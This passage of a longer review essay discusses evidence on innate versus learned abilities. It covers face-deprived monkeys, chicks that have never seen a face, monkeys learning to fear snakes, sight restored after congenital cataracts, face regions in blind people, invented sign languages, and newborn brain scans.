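Species might matter too. Sgadò, Pross and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing in animal models*, note that Japanese macaques without experience of faces respond to faces of any species, while rhesus monkeys strongly prefer their own species by three months. In *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* (2016), infants preferred faces of their own species from birth, but this preference later reversed. Sgadò and colleagues also cite three-week-old rhesus monkeys that seemed to have a coarse representation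 of faces despite being raised without seeing any, so a species difference cannot simply mean that rhesus monkeys lack an innate preference.

Those infants were much younger than the Harvard monkeys, which saw no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old. Monkeys' vision matures roughly four times as fast as humans', so 90 days corresponds to about a year in a child. In Morton and Johnson's theory, the newborn's preference fades within about two months as the cortex takes over, so the Harvard tests may have come too late to detect it. But Sugita's monkeys were even older, so timing alone cannot explain both results.

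A critic could argue that the Harvard monkeys were born with face patches, or with an interest in faces, and lost them through disuse. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that a long deprivation might disrupt the development of the cortex and behaviour, especially if early attention to faces normally guides it. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found face patches at birth, and that an innate preference that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. They are right that the two are hard to distinguish, but Hubel and Wiesel's work on kittens shows that some innate circuits do need experience to survive. Testing deprived monkeys repeatedly from the first days of life would be a better way to decide between these explanations.

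Later work with face-deprived monkeys shows that the effects last. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) tested three of these monkeys, which had been seeing faces for two, three and five years. Only the monkey with five years' experience had stopped preferring hands. In all three, neurons in the temporal lobe responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and the researchers could not read a face's identity or expression from these neurons as they could in normal monkeys. Another account by Sharma and colleagues, of monkeys with the same history, puts more emphasis on recovery. It reports that the animals became interested in faces and developed some face-selective responses, but that their neurons kept the mixed selectivity.

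The lasting deficit suggests a sensitive period for learning about faces. This fits both accounts, because an innate face region might not grow back once lost, and a region that had specialised in hands might not fully switch to faces. The monkey experiments show that normal face patches need early experience of faces, but whether a monkey's first interest in faces is innate remains open.

### Chicks that have never seen a face

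Testing newly hatched chicks avoids most of the problems of working with monkeys. Chicks can see well and walk on their first day, so researchers can test them before long deprivation does damage. Researchers can also keep the egg and the hatchling in complete darkness until the test. Sgadò and colleagues note that this does not harm a chick's visual system the way it would harm that of many mammals.

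In the 1980s Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a red box. The chicks also preferred the hen to a box covered with scrambled pieces of hen skin, so its colour and texture did not explain the preference. The hen's head alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. A stuffed polecat did too, even though polecats eat chicks, so chicks are clearly not guided to their mother by a detailed picture of a hen.

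Chicks do not always have this preference at hatching. In a 1995 experiment by Hampton and colleagues, it appeared two to five hours after the chicks had moved about, been handled or heard a hen's calls. None of these experiences could teach a chick what a hen looks like, so the preference is innate, even though some experience has to trigger it.

Later tests used simpler pictures. In 2010, Orsola Rosa Salva and colleagues showed that chicks approached a face-like pattern rather than other symmetrical patterns, even when the patterns had the same number of features in the upper half, so top-heaviness, the main rival explanation for human newborns' preference for faces, cannot explain the chicks' choice. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011), Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues showed chicks and human newborns the same two images, a human face and a patch of visual noise with the same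 colours and mixture of coarse and fine detail. The babies looked longer at the face, and the chicks walked towards it and stayed near it.

Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a region near the back of the forebrain, in young chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons responded strongly to three dark features arranged like a face, but much less when the pattern was upside down, asymmetric or missing some of the features.

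The recordings alone would be weak evidence of an innate face detector, since random networks also contain face-selective units, but the chicks' behaviour is further evidence of one. The recordings do not prove that these neurons make a chick approach the pattern. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think the neurons may pass on signals from a detector deeper in the brain, since the neural activity distinguishes the face-like pattern very soon after it appears.

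### What a bird can show about a primate

Chicks that have never seen a face still respond to the arrangement of one, so a genome can somehow supply the growth rules for that response. This rules out the objection that a face-like arrangement is too complicated for development to build.

Concluding that primates have the same mechanism is a bigger step, because the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. Young tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, which could mean that the detector is very old and that mammals inherited it too. But different lineages can evolve similar mechanisms independently, and chicks need this one more urgently because they must find and follow their mother within days, while a newborn monkey clings to its mother.

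The chick brain recordings are even harder to apply to primates. Sgadò and colleagues compare the region containing the face neurons to the prefrontal cortex of mammals, at the front of the brain, whereas monkeys' face patches are in the temporal lobe. Kobylkov and Vallortigara acknowledge that nobody knows how adult chickens recognise individuals, so it is unclear whether the innate neurons help build anything like a face patch. The chick results make an innate face detector in newborn primates more plausible, but they have no bearing on the finding that monkeys' face patches need experience.

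### Learning to fear snakes

Snakes have killed primates for tens of millions of years, so an innate fear of them would be useful. In 1980, Susan Mineka and colleagues found that wild-born rhesus monkeys still feared snakes after years in captivity. The researchers put food behind an open-topped clear box with a snake in it and timed how long each monkey took to reach across. The wild-born monkeys hesitated or refused, but most monkeys raised in the laboratory took the food.

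The laboratory monkeys could quickly learn to fear snakes, however. In 1984 Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let six young monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to snakes. Five of the six soon became intensely afraid and were still afraid three months later, although no snake had ever hurt them.

Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey, and published the results in 1989. They edited videotapes so that the same terrified monkey seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, a toy rabbit or some flowers. Monkeys that watched the tapes for 12 sessions came to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the rabbit or the flowers.

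In a second set of experiments, from 1990, monkeys watched videotapes that showed both snakes and flowers. Those that saw another monkey fear the snake and ignore the flowers became afraid of snakes. Others saw the reverse and became afraid of neither. Cook and Mineka also tested whether monkeys learn more easily about snakes in general, by using the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food rewards. The monkeys learned equally well with both, so the advantage of snakes was specific to fear.

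The observers had grown up without snakes, so they could not have learned beforehand that snakes are dangerous. But the experiments compared too few objects to show which feature matters. It might be a long body, scales or something else that the toy snake and toy crocodile share.

### How unafraid are monkeys that have never seen a snake?

Eric Nelson, Steven Shelton and Ned Kalin (2003) later found that most laboratory-born rhesus monkeys became slightly more cautious when they first saw a snake. A few reacted as strongly as wild-born monkeys, but their reaction soon wore off. When Cook and Mineka's observer monkeys learned to fear snakes, they might therefore have been partly strengthening a wariness they already had.

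Monkeys that have never encountered a snake may also notice snakes especially quickly. Masahiro Shibasaki and Nobuyuki Kawai (2009) trained three laboratory-reared Japanese macaques to pick out the odd picture in a set. The monkeys found a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. In 2013 Quan Van Le and colleagues recorded from the pulvinar, a structure below the cortex, in two macaques with no known experience of snakes. Many neurons there responded faster and more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes. Both studies used very few animals, and neither result is evidence of fear, because an animal can notice something quickly without being afraid of it.

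Human babies show a similar mix of interest and calm. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) showed babies films of snakes and other animals, with a recording of either a frightened or a happy voice. The babies looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the voice made no such difference for other animals. It made no difference with still photographs of snakes either, so the way a snake moves may matter. Nothing in the babies' behaviour suggested that they feared the snakes.

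Experiments on adults give less support to the idea that humans learn to fear snakes in a special way. In a typical experiment, people receive mild electric shocks while they look at pictures, and researchers measure how long the resulting fear lasts after the shocks stop. If evolution has prepared people to fear snakes, the fear should last longer for pictures of snakes than for flowers. Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 2018 and found that most did not show this.

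Some animals seem to recognise a dangerous snake without having learned to. Susan Smith (1975) hand-reared turquoise-browed motmots, tropical birds that eat small snakes and lizards, and offered them painted wooden rods. The birds avoided rods with yellow and red rings, the pattern of a venomous coral snake. They pecked at rods with green and blue rings, and at rods with yellow and red stripes along their length.

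### Innate knowledge and a readiness to learn

The motmot does not have to learn to avoid coral snakes, and because it attacks small snakes, one mistake with a coral snake could be fatal. A rhesus monkey can usually learn from its companions, so a readiness to learn is more useful to it than a fixed fear. In a 1986 study by Mineka and Cook, most monkeys that had first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes did not become afraid when they later watched a frightened one. This kind of learning lets a monkey adjust to whether the local snakes are dangerous, but a monkey that grows up without a frightened companion may never come to fear them.

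A readiness to learn about snakes still requires something innate about snakes. The same lesson can have different effects for snakes and flowers only if the monkey's brain already responds differently to the two. The innate part might be as crude as a response to a long, curved shape, with the monkey learning the rest from a frightened companion.

The readiness to form face patches seems to contain much less innate knowledge than the readiness to fear snakes. Monkeys develop patches for faces, hands or human symbols, depending on what they see and what matters to them, and the process may need only a retinotopic map and cells that favour certain simple shapes. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of Cook and Mineka's experiment for face patches. Such an experiment would give young monkeys equal exposure to faces and to another equally rewarding object whose image falls on the same part of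 the retina. If faces still produced patches sooner or more reliably, that would show that the cortex has an innate readiness for faces in particular.

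## People who grew up without sight or without a language

Researchers cannot ethically deprive children of sight or language, but illness, poverty and isolation sometimes do. Some children are born with cataracts so dense that they can see light but not shapes, and they don't have surgery until years later. Others never see at all. Many deaf children grow up without a language they can perceive because their hearing parents don't know sign language.

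These natural experiments are limited because many involve only 5 to 15 people, and it is not always clear when a child's sight failed. The brain also changes during deprivation, and some changes persist after people gain sight. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* describes 14 people born with dense cataracts who had gained sight an average of 14 years earlier. Sounds still dampened their visual cortex's earliest response to what they saw. *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans* reports an unusual balance between excitatory and inhibitory chemicals in the visual cortex of similar patients. The brain of a ten-year-old who sees for the first time therefore differs from a newborn's, and the child may have lost abilities that newborns have.

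### First sight in late childhood

Project Prakash, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has searched since 2005 for Indian children whose blindness is treatable but whose families could not afford or reach a surgeon. It has given sight to more than 500 of them, according to *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery*.

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, and then suddenly gained sight, could tell them apart just by looking. Locke thought not. If sight and touch share an innate concept of shape, the answer should be yes. Some people who grew up without sight have helped to test this.

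In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five Prakash patients aged 8 to 17, who could tell light from dark before treatment but could not make out shapes. Within two days of treatment, each patient examined a simple toy shape and then chose the same shape from a pair. The patients were right 98% of the time when they felt all the shapes and 92% when they saw them all. When they felt the first shape and had to find it by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three patients took the test again later, two of them within a week, and did much better, although the shapes were new and nobody had trained them.

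The patients' knowledge of shape did not transfer from touch to sight at first, but they could link the two after only days of ordinary experience. Held and colleagues suggested that the brain circuits for this link might already have been in place. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that the patients could have matched shapes by sight using simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing them as solid objects. If so, they had no visual perception of solid shape to compare with what they felt, and the test is weak evidence about whether the link is innate.

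The Wall Street Journal (2017) describes newly sighted children who immediately saw a line illusion the way other people do, although the illusion might seem to depend on learning about distance and perspective.

Telling faces from other things took much longer. *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness* (Gandhi, Swami and colleagues, 2017) followed five Prakash patients who gained sight between the ages of 9 and 17. The children viewed 300 images ranging from vaguely face-like patterns to real faces, including some that a face-finding program had mistaken for faces. *Children with restored vision demonstrate acquired face perception ability* (Packham, 2017) reports that the children at first showed no bias towards any of the images. Over several months they began to favour the more face-like patterns, and eventually they could tell these from real faces.

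Gandhi and colleagues argue that an innate face template, if it had survived the years of blindness, would have worked immediately. A child with a crude template might mistake many of the lookalikes for faces, but the template should at least have produced a bias towards them. The researchers accept, however, that a template could exist at birth and disappear through disuse. A subcortical mechanism that only directs the gaze also might not help a child tell whether a picture is a face.

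### Babies who gained sight within months

Babies treated early are a better test of what exists at birth. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues tested seven babies aged 5 to 25 weeks within an hour of receiving the contact lenses that gave them their first focused sight after cataract surgery. Four preferred three squares arranged like a face to the same squares upside down, one preferred the inverted pattern and two had no preference. Babies with normal sight have usually lost the newborn preference for the upright pattern by this age, and none of the seven age-matched controls had it.

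One of the four was 25 weeks old, so a newborn's preference for the face-like pattern may last for months in a baby who cannot see, and may fade in other babies because of what they see rather than because they grow older. But four babies out of seven is weak evidence. Three of the babies were retested after three to six weeks of sight, and none preferred the face-like pattern. These three had not preferred it before either, so the retest did not settle whether seeing makes the preference fade.

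The results for a second preference were more consistent. By 12 weeks, babies normally prefer a drawn face to its photographic negative. Among babies at least that old, all the controls showed this preference, but none of the four patients did. Two patients whom the researchers tested again after 11 weeks of sight had acquired it. This later stage of face detection thus seems to require visual experience, unlike the newborn stage.

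### The lasting cost of a few months

Early cataracts can also affect how people, for years after surgery, perceive faces. In *Early visual experience and face processing*, Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested 14 patients aged 9 to 21 who had lacked focused sight for their first two to six months but had since had at least nine years of vision. On each trial, the patients saw two faces in quick succession and judged whether the faces were the same.

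| How the faces differed | Patients correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the eyes and mouth | 80% | 79% |
| Spacing of the eyes and mouth | 62% | 81% |

Guessing would give 50%. Patients who had been blind for two months were about as bad at judging spacing as those who had been blind for six, and poor eyesight did not explain the result. The same laboratory later found that such patients judged spacing normally in monkey faces and houses, so the problem seems to be specific to human faces.

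The patients also did not combine the parts of a face in the usual way. When the top half of one face is joined to the bottom half of another, most people see what looks like a new person, so they find it hard to notice when two such faces have the same top half. In *Impairment in Holistic Face Processing Following Early Visual Deprivation*, Le Grand and colleagues report that controls noticed the match 56% of the time when the halves were aligned and 86% of the time when they were not. Twelve patients scored 76% in both conditions. They did better than the controls on the aligned faces because the bottom half did not distract them.

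In 2003 the group tested 20 people born with a cataract in only one eye. In young infants each eye sends its signals mainly to the opposite side of the brain, so a cataract in the left eye mostly deprives the right hemisphere. The ten patients with left-eye cataracts were about as poor at judging spacing as people who had had cataracts in both eyes, even though they took the test with a healthy right eye open. The ten with right-eye cataracts performed normally. Even early in life, the right hemisphere therefore appears to be better prepared than the left to learn about faces, but it needs visual input in infancy.

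Face detection recovers much better than this. Mondloch, Segalowitz and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face detection*, showed 11 patients faces reduced to patches of pure black and white, mixed with scrambled versions. The patients, aged 9 to 20, were as fast and accurate as controls on a task that six-year-olds with normal sight find hard. But in a similar group of adults, electrodes on the scalp recorded unusually large brain responses, which were larger in those who had been without sight for longer. The patients may be using abnormal circuits to perform this well.

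Blindness from birth has larger effects when it lasts for years before surgery. Röder, Ley and colleagues (2013) looked for an electrical brain response that is normally stronger for faces than for houses and other images. They found no such difference in people who were born with cataracts and had surgery late, but the response was normal in people whose cataracts had developed later in life. Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired rapid neural face categorization after reversing long-lasting congenital blindness*, used a different test, in which six images appeared every second and every fifth image was a face. The brains of patients born with cataracts responded at the rate at which faces appeared, but more weakly and later than those of controls. Some ability to tell faces from objects evidently develops, even if one of its usual electrical signs is missing.

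Recognising individuals may be the hardest part of sight to recover. Project Prakash followed patients treated at ages from 5 to 23. Three or more years after surgery, those whose sight had been worse than a newborn's had learned to recognise bicycles and flowers, but were no better at recognising faces. Volunteers wearing goggles that blurred their vision about as much recognised faces better than these patients did. Patients whose sight before surgery had been about as good as a newborn's improved on both faces and objects.

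The researchers suggest that blurry early vision forces the visual system to combine information from the whole face, and that patients who go straight from blindness to sharper vision never learn to do this. This would explain why recognising objects suffers less than recognising faces, since people can recognise objects from local details. But the difference between the two groups of patients was not significant in the overall analysis, so the idea needs testing in a larger study.

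Sight gained late can still be very useful. *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness* describes a woman who was blind until she had surgery at 12. Twenty years later she could not see fine detail but was proficient at a wide range of more complex visual tasks.

### Face regions in people who have never seen

In sighted adults, the ventrotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, contains regions that respond most to certain categories of things. The best known, the fusiform face area, lies in much the same place in everyone. If such regions depended on visual experience, people blind from birth should lack them.

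According to MindBlog (2017), Job van den Hurk and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people blind from birth as they listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The categories produced different patterns of activity in the ventrotemporal cortex, and the layout was much like that in sighted people. The researchers could use the patterns from blind people to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, which used a richer set of sounds, found similar boundaries between categories in people blind from an early age.

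Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 15 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. In both groups, part of the fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex where the face area lies, responded more to the faces. According to MIT News, the sighted people might have pictured the faces they were touching, but this cannot explain the response in the blind participants. Seven of the blind participants were also tested with sounds, and the same area responded more to laughing and chewing than to other noises, Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports.

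In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained adults blind from birth to recognise faces using a device that turns images into sound. Their fusiform gyrus then responded more to the trained faces than to other categories, and its response depended on whether a face was upright. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, found a similar preference for simple drawn faces, though only in the left hemisphere. These regions can therefore process the shape of a face through hearing.

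### Do connections fix the location?

Murty and colleagues also investigated why the face area is in the same place in everyone. They measured how closely activity in each part of the fusiform gyrus rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. This pattern of connections predicted which parts preferred faces, and a formula derived from either the sighted or the blind group also worked for the other. According to Medical Xpress' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* (2020), Kanwisher concluded that the brain is constrained from birth by connections to higher-level regions, and that these connections may help create the face area.

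The results are strong evidence that the face area can develop in its usual place without vision. They are weaker evidence for connections that exist at birth, because the participants were adults and decades of use could have shaped their connections. Two regions can also be active together without a direct link if both receive signals from a third.

The blind participants had some experience of faces, since they had touched their own and heard other people's voices and laughter all their lives. Their face areas therefore need not be innate. This experience may also be why the results differ from those in face-deprived monkeys, which could see but had little contact with faces. Both results fit Arcaro and Livingstone's explanation that specialised regions come from a general-purpose layout combined with experience. Part of that layout survives blindness. *Functional reorganization of the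 visual cortex in blindness*, a review of brain connections in blind people by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the early visual areas keep connections consistent with a retinotopic map even in people born without eyes.

It is also unclear whether the region has the same function in blind people as in sighted people. *Preference for animate domain sounds in the fusiform gyrus of blind individuals* found that the usual site of the face area responded to sounds of facial expressions that are clearly tied to particular facial movements. On this account, a sound activates the region when an action links the sound to a shape. Xiao and colleagues make the broader point that two regions can respond most strongly to the same category and have similar connections, yet process different information.

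Evolution cannot have built a brain region for reading, but sighted readers have a region that responds to written words, and it is in a consistent place near areas involved in language. *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* found that, in people blind from an early age, areas sighted people use for reading represented a Braille letter in the same way whichever hand had read it. This suggests that a region's connections can determine its location even when nothing about its content is innate.

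Skilled sighted readers treat a letter and its mirror image as different, as they must to distinguish "b" from "d". *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* ran a more specific test by looking for the corresponding brain response in blind Braille readers. It found this response in other areas, including part of the parietal lobe, but not in the usual word region. In blind people, this region may instead process the sounds or meanings of words.

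Sight makes a bigger difference further back in the brain. In people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex respond to spoken sentences and mental arithmetic, and are more strongly connected than usual to frontal regions. Xiao and colleagues report that the connections of the primary visual cortex also vary more among blind people than among sighted people. Connections may therefore steer an area towards one kind of information, but they do not fix what the area is used for.

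### Languages that children invent

Deaf children who can't hear speech and haven't been exposed to a sign language usually invent gestures, known as home sign, to communicate with their families. Home sign is relevant to the argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone, because these children have no model of grammar at all.

Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children pointed at things, mimed actions and strung these gestures together in a consistent order. They usually put the thing acted on before the action, as in "cheese eat". Some strings expressed more than one idea. The children's gestures were more like those of the children in the other country than those of their own mothers, so they had probably not copied this structure from their mothers.

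The children's word order may reflect how people think about events in general, rather than anything specific to language. In 2008 Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events using only their hands. Nearly all of them put the object before the action, including those whose own languages use the opposite order.

Home sign also lacks things that every established sign language has. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied adult home signers in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. When describing a group of more than three things, the signers often held up roughly but not exactly the right number of fingers. They also made mistakes when matching one such group to another, a task that requires no words. They had developed an approximate sense of number without a language, but not a reliable grasp of exact numbers above three.

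In Nicaragua, researchers watched a shared language develop from such beginnings. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A school for special education opened in Managua in 1977 and a vocational school followed a few years later, and hundreds of deaf children soon attended them. Teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children gestured to one another in the playground and on the bus. New pupils learned from older ones, and the gestures became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

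Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) compared ten signers from each of three successive cohorts with ten hearing Spanish speakers. All described a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street. The hearing speakers' gestures showed the wobble and the descent in a single movement, since the two happen at the same time. Most of the first cohort's signs did too. The second and third cohorts usually made one sign for the manner of movement and another for its direction. Separate signs look less like the event, but signers can recombine them to describe other events.

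Younger signers had introduced this change, and older ones had not adopted it even though they met the younger ones. Senghas and Marie Coppola (2001) found a similar pattern in the use of space. Signers can make two signs in the same location to show that they concern the same person. Those who had joined the community as young children, after it had existed for several years, did this most. The later cohorts had both a richer language to learn from and an early start, so the studies can't fully separate the effects of the two. But adults exposed to the same language did not do as well.

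| Feature | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|
| Consistent order, and several ideas in one sentence | In one child's home sign |
| A vocabulary shared by many people | In the first Nicaraguan cohort |
| Regular use of location to link signs | Mainly in later cohorts |
| Separate signs for manner and direction | Mainly in later cohorts |
| Signs built from a small set of meaningless parts | Only beginning after about three generations in a Bedouin village |

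The last row comes from work by Wendy Sandler and colleagues on a sign language that arose in the Negev desert. Its signers settled on a regular word order within a generation, but different people still formed the same sign in noticeably different ways. The parts that make up a sign correspond to the sounds that make up a spoken word.

### A first language learned late

Even when a full language is available, the age at which people start learning it affects how well they learn it. Elissa Newport (1990) tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least thirty years. Some had started learning it at birth, some between the ages of four and six, and some after twelve. All had mastered its basic word order, but the later they had started, the more trouble they had with the small changes to a sign that carry grammatical meaning, as verb endings do in English.

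Learning a second language in adolescence is also hard, so age alone might explain this. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) therefore compared two groups of deaf adults who had begun to sign at similar ages in later childhood. One group had learned a spoken language before becoming deaf, while the other had been deaf from birth and had little early experience of any language. The first group was much better at judging whether signed sentences were grammatical. Their early experience of a spoken language had helped them learn a signed one later.

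Genie, an American girl whose father kept her isolated until she was 13, is a more famous but less useful case. She learned many words but never learned normal grammar. Severe abuse and neglect could have caused some of her difficulties, whereas many deaf late learners grew up in caring families.

In both language and vision, basic structure develops despite an early lack of input, but full adult skill depends on the right experience early in life. People who learn to sign late can put words in order but struggle with finer grammar. People treated for early cataracts can detect a face but struggle with the spacing of its features, which helps to distinguish one person from another. Turning a home signer's few ordered gestures into a complete language takes other people and later generations of learners.

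## Brain scans of newborns and infants

A newborn that turns towards a face might be using structures deep in the brain, as Morton and Johnson proposed, or it might already be using its cortex. Its behaviour looks the same either way, so researchers have tried to record babies' brain activity, which is hard because babies wriggle, fall asleep and look away.

### What the scans measure

In most fMRI experiments on vision, the baby has to lie awake in the scanner and watch pictures or films. Researchers can locate responses to within a few millimetres, but they lose a lot of data because the baby moves.

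Resting-state fMRI avoids this problem because the baby can sleep. Activity in every part of the brain rises and falls on its own, and researchers usually study slow waves that last about 12 to 100 seconds, according to *MRI of the Neonatal Brain*. They call two regions functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together. Researchers can use the method on hundreds of newborns and even on fetuses, but the results depend heavily on where they draw the borders of each region.

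Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It can track changes within thousandths of a second but can only roughly locate their source in the brain.

Two brain regions can be connected before either works as it does in adults. In *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned newborn macaques. In the first few weeks, pictures activated only the relay station between the eyes and the cortex and, weakly, part of the primary visual cortex. But when the monkeys were looking at nothing, activity in the primary visual cortex already rose and fell with activity in the rest of the visual system. The connected areas already had a retinotopic layout, and they matched the visual areas that the researchers mapped in the same monkeys more than a year later.

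Electrodes in the brains of infant monkeys had detected some visual responses that fMRI missed, so these areas were not completely unresponsive. But researchers could not have worked out from the connections alone what the areas responded to, or whether they responded at all.

### Connections at birth and before

In 2020 Frederik Kamps and colleagues examined sleeping babies about four weeks old to see how the brain regions that respond to faces or scenes in adults were connected. The future face regions were already more strongly connected with each other than with the future scene regions, and the scene regions were also more strongly connected with each other than with the face regions. The face regions had stronger links to the part of the primary visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze, and the scene regions to the part that handles the edges of the visual field.

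These connections could exist because evolution prepared a network for faces. But they are also required by Arcaro and Livingstone's theory that the brain comes to process faces in a particular place because babies look straight at them. It is risky to infer a function from a connection. In newborns, for example, language areas are already linked more strongly to the future site of the written-word region than to neighbouring regions, years before the child learns to read.

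In the largest study of the newborn visual system, Ayzenberg and Arcaro (2025) analysed scans of 584 newborns from the Developing Human Connectome Project, a British collection open to all researchers. *Functional organization of the human visual system at birth* reports three separate pathways leading forward from the back of the brain. In adults, the dorsal pathway, which runs over the top, helps to locate things and guide movement, and the ventral pathway, which runs along the underside, helps to recognise things. The lateral pathway runs along the side. Macaques have only two such pathways, so Ayzenberg and Arcaro suggest that the human layout comes from the brain's own development rather than from experience.

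The dorsal areas had nearly adult-like connections even at the earliest ages in the sample, before the usual time of birth. The ventral areas, which include the future face region, were still immature. Ayzenberg and Arcaro describe the ventral areas as ready for experience to refine them. That is a reasonable guess, but these areas could also be immature because they develop slowly on a built-in timetable, and one set of scans around birth can't show which explanation is right.

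Work on awake babies also suggests that the dorsal side develops early. *Map of Visual Activity in the Infant Brain* (Weaver, 2015) describes fMRI scans that Maria Concetta Morrone and colleagues took of seven-week-olds. Although the babies saw little detail, their cortex could already combine the motion they saw with signals from the balance organs.

Other connections are missing at birth. *The Developing Human Connectome Project*, a study of 337 babies from the same collection, found adult-like layouts in the networks for vision, hearing, touch and movement, but not a complete default mode network, which in adults is most active when the mind wanders. In blind adults, the parts of the visual cortex that respond to language and to arithmetic connect with different frontal areas, and sighted adults have a weak version of this pattern. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between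 occipital and non-visual networks* found no such pattern in 475 babies.

### The social pathway

Chawarska, Vernetti and colleagues at Yale studied whether brain connections in the first weeks of life predict how babies behave (*Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth*, 2025). They measured connectivity in two pathways in each half of the brain. The ventral pathway leads to the fusiform face area. What they call the social perception pathway runs along the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the side of the brain that in adults responds to moving faces, gaze and speech. In 310 newborns, both pathways had clear connectivity on both sides of the brain, and it was stronger in the social perception pathway.

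In a separate group of 37 babies, the researchers measured connectivity soon after birth and then, at four months, showed them films of a person talking among four toys. Babies with a better-connected social pathway on the right side of the brain spent more of the time looking at the face (a correlation of 0.46). Connectivity in the other three pathways had no reliable link with looking at the face.

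The result needs to be replicated. With 37 babies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7, and the gap between 0.46 and the next-highest correlation, 0.21, could easily be due to chance. Some of the babies had relatives with autism, so the sample was not typical. Despite the words "at birth" in the title, the babies were four weeks old on average when scanned and had already seen faces for many hours.

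*Development of the social perception pathway across the third trimester of gestation* (Chawarska, Scheinost and colleagues, 2026) covers earlier development, using scans of 110 fetuses and 477 newborns. Both pathways already had positive connectivity at 28 weeks of pregnancy, about three months before the due date. In the right social pathway, the connectivity score stayed flat until 34 weeks (0.15 and then 0.12), then rose to 0.27 by 40 weeks and 0.37 by 44. The score in the right ventral pathway hardly changed overall, from 0.20 to 0.22. There was no reliable connection between the right fusiform face area and the right superior temporal sulcus before 40 weeks, and only a weak one after that.

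Part of the rise in the social pathway's strength coincides with the switch from fetal to newborn scans, which the researchers collected and processed differently. But the pathway also strengthened between 40 and 44 weeks, when all the scans were of newborns, and the 45 babies scanned both before and after birth followed much the same course. A general fault in the method should also have affected the right ventral pathway.

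If these links exist in the womb, they cannot depend on seeing faces, but they don't show that the regions process faces at that age. The researchers located the regions by adjusting their positions in adults to fit a smaller brain, so the name "fusiform face area" describes what the tissue will do later.

### First responses to faces

Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG from babies between one and four days old. The babies watched drawings of three blobs in a head shape fade in and out 0.8 times per second, and the researchers looked for brain activity with the same rhythm. This activity was stronger when the blobs formed an upright face than when the pattern was upside down. The researchers estimated that the activity came partly from the cortex, in areas that overlap with the adult face network and lie mostly on the right.

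This is the best evidence that the cortex takes part in face detection within days of birth. It doesn't rule out a subcortical detector, and *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* interprets the recordings as evidence of a fast subcortical route alongside slower cortical areas. EEG is poor at locating sources, especially deep ones, so the cortex could be responding to signals from subcortical areas. The upright pattern is also top-heavy while the inverted one isn't, so top-heaviness could explain the difference, rather than resemblance to a face.

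Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2013), in *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, measured blood oxygen in newborns' brains by shining near-infrared light through the skull. Parts of the cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. Babies who were only hours older showed a stronger response, and the researchers acknowledged that even brief contact with carers might have contributed. Another possible explanation is that the cortex matures quickly in those hours.

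Films of real faces have given clearer results in slightly older babies. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, showed babies aged two to nine months films of children's faces, hands and feet, moving toys and landscapes during fMRI. For each baby, they used part of the data to find the spots in a large search area that responded most to faces, then used the rest to check whether those spots responded more to faces than to the other images. This keeps random noise from being mistaken for a real difference. Thirty-three babies had enough data for this test.

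In the babies as a group, the approximate site of the fusiform face area responded more to faces than to each of the other categories. So did three other regions, including one in the superior temporal sulcus and one in the frontal lobe. The younger half, aged about two to five months, already showed this preference in the fusiform region and the superior temporal sulcus. The paper also counts the frontal region as selective at this age, although the difference between faces and objects there fell just short of statistical significance. A region further back in the brain, which handles the parts of a face in adults, was selective only in the older half.

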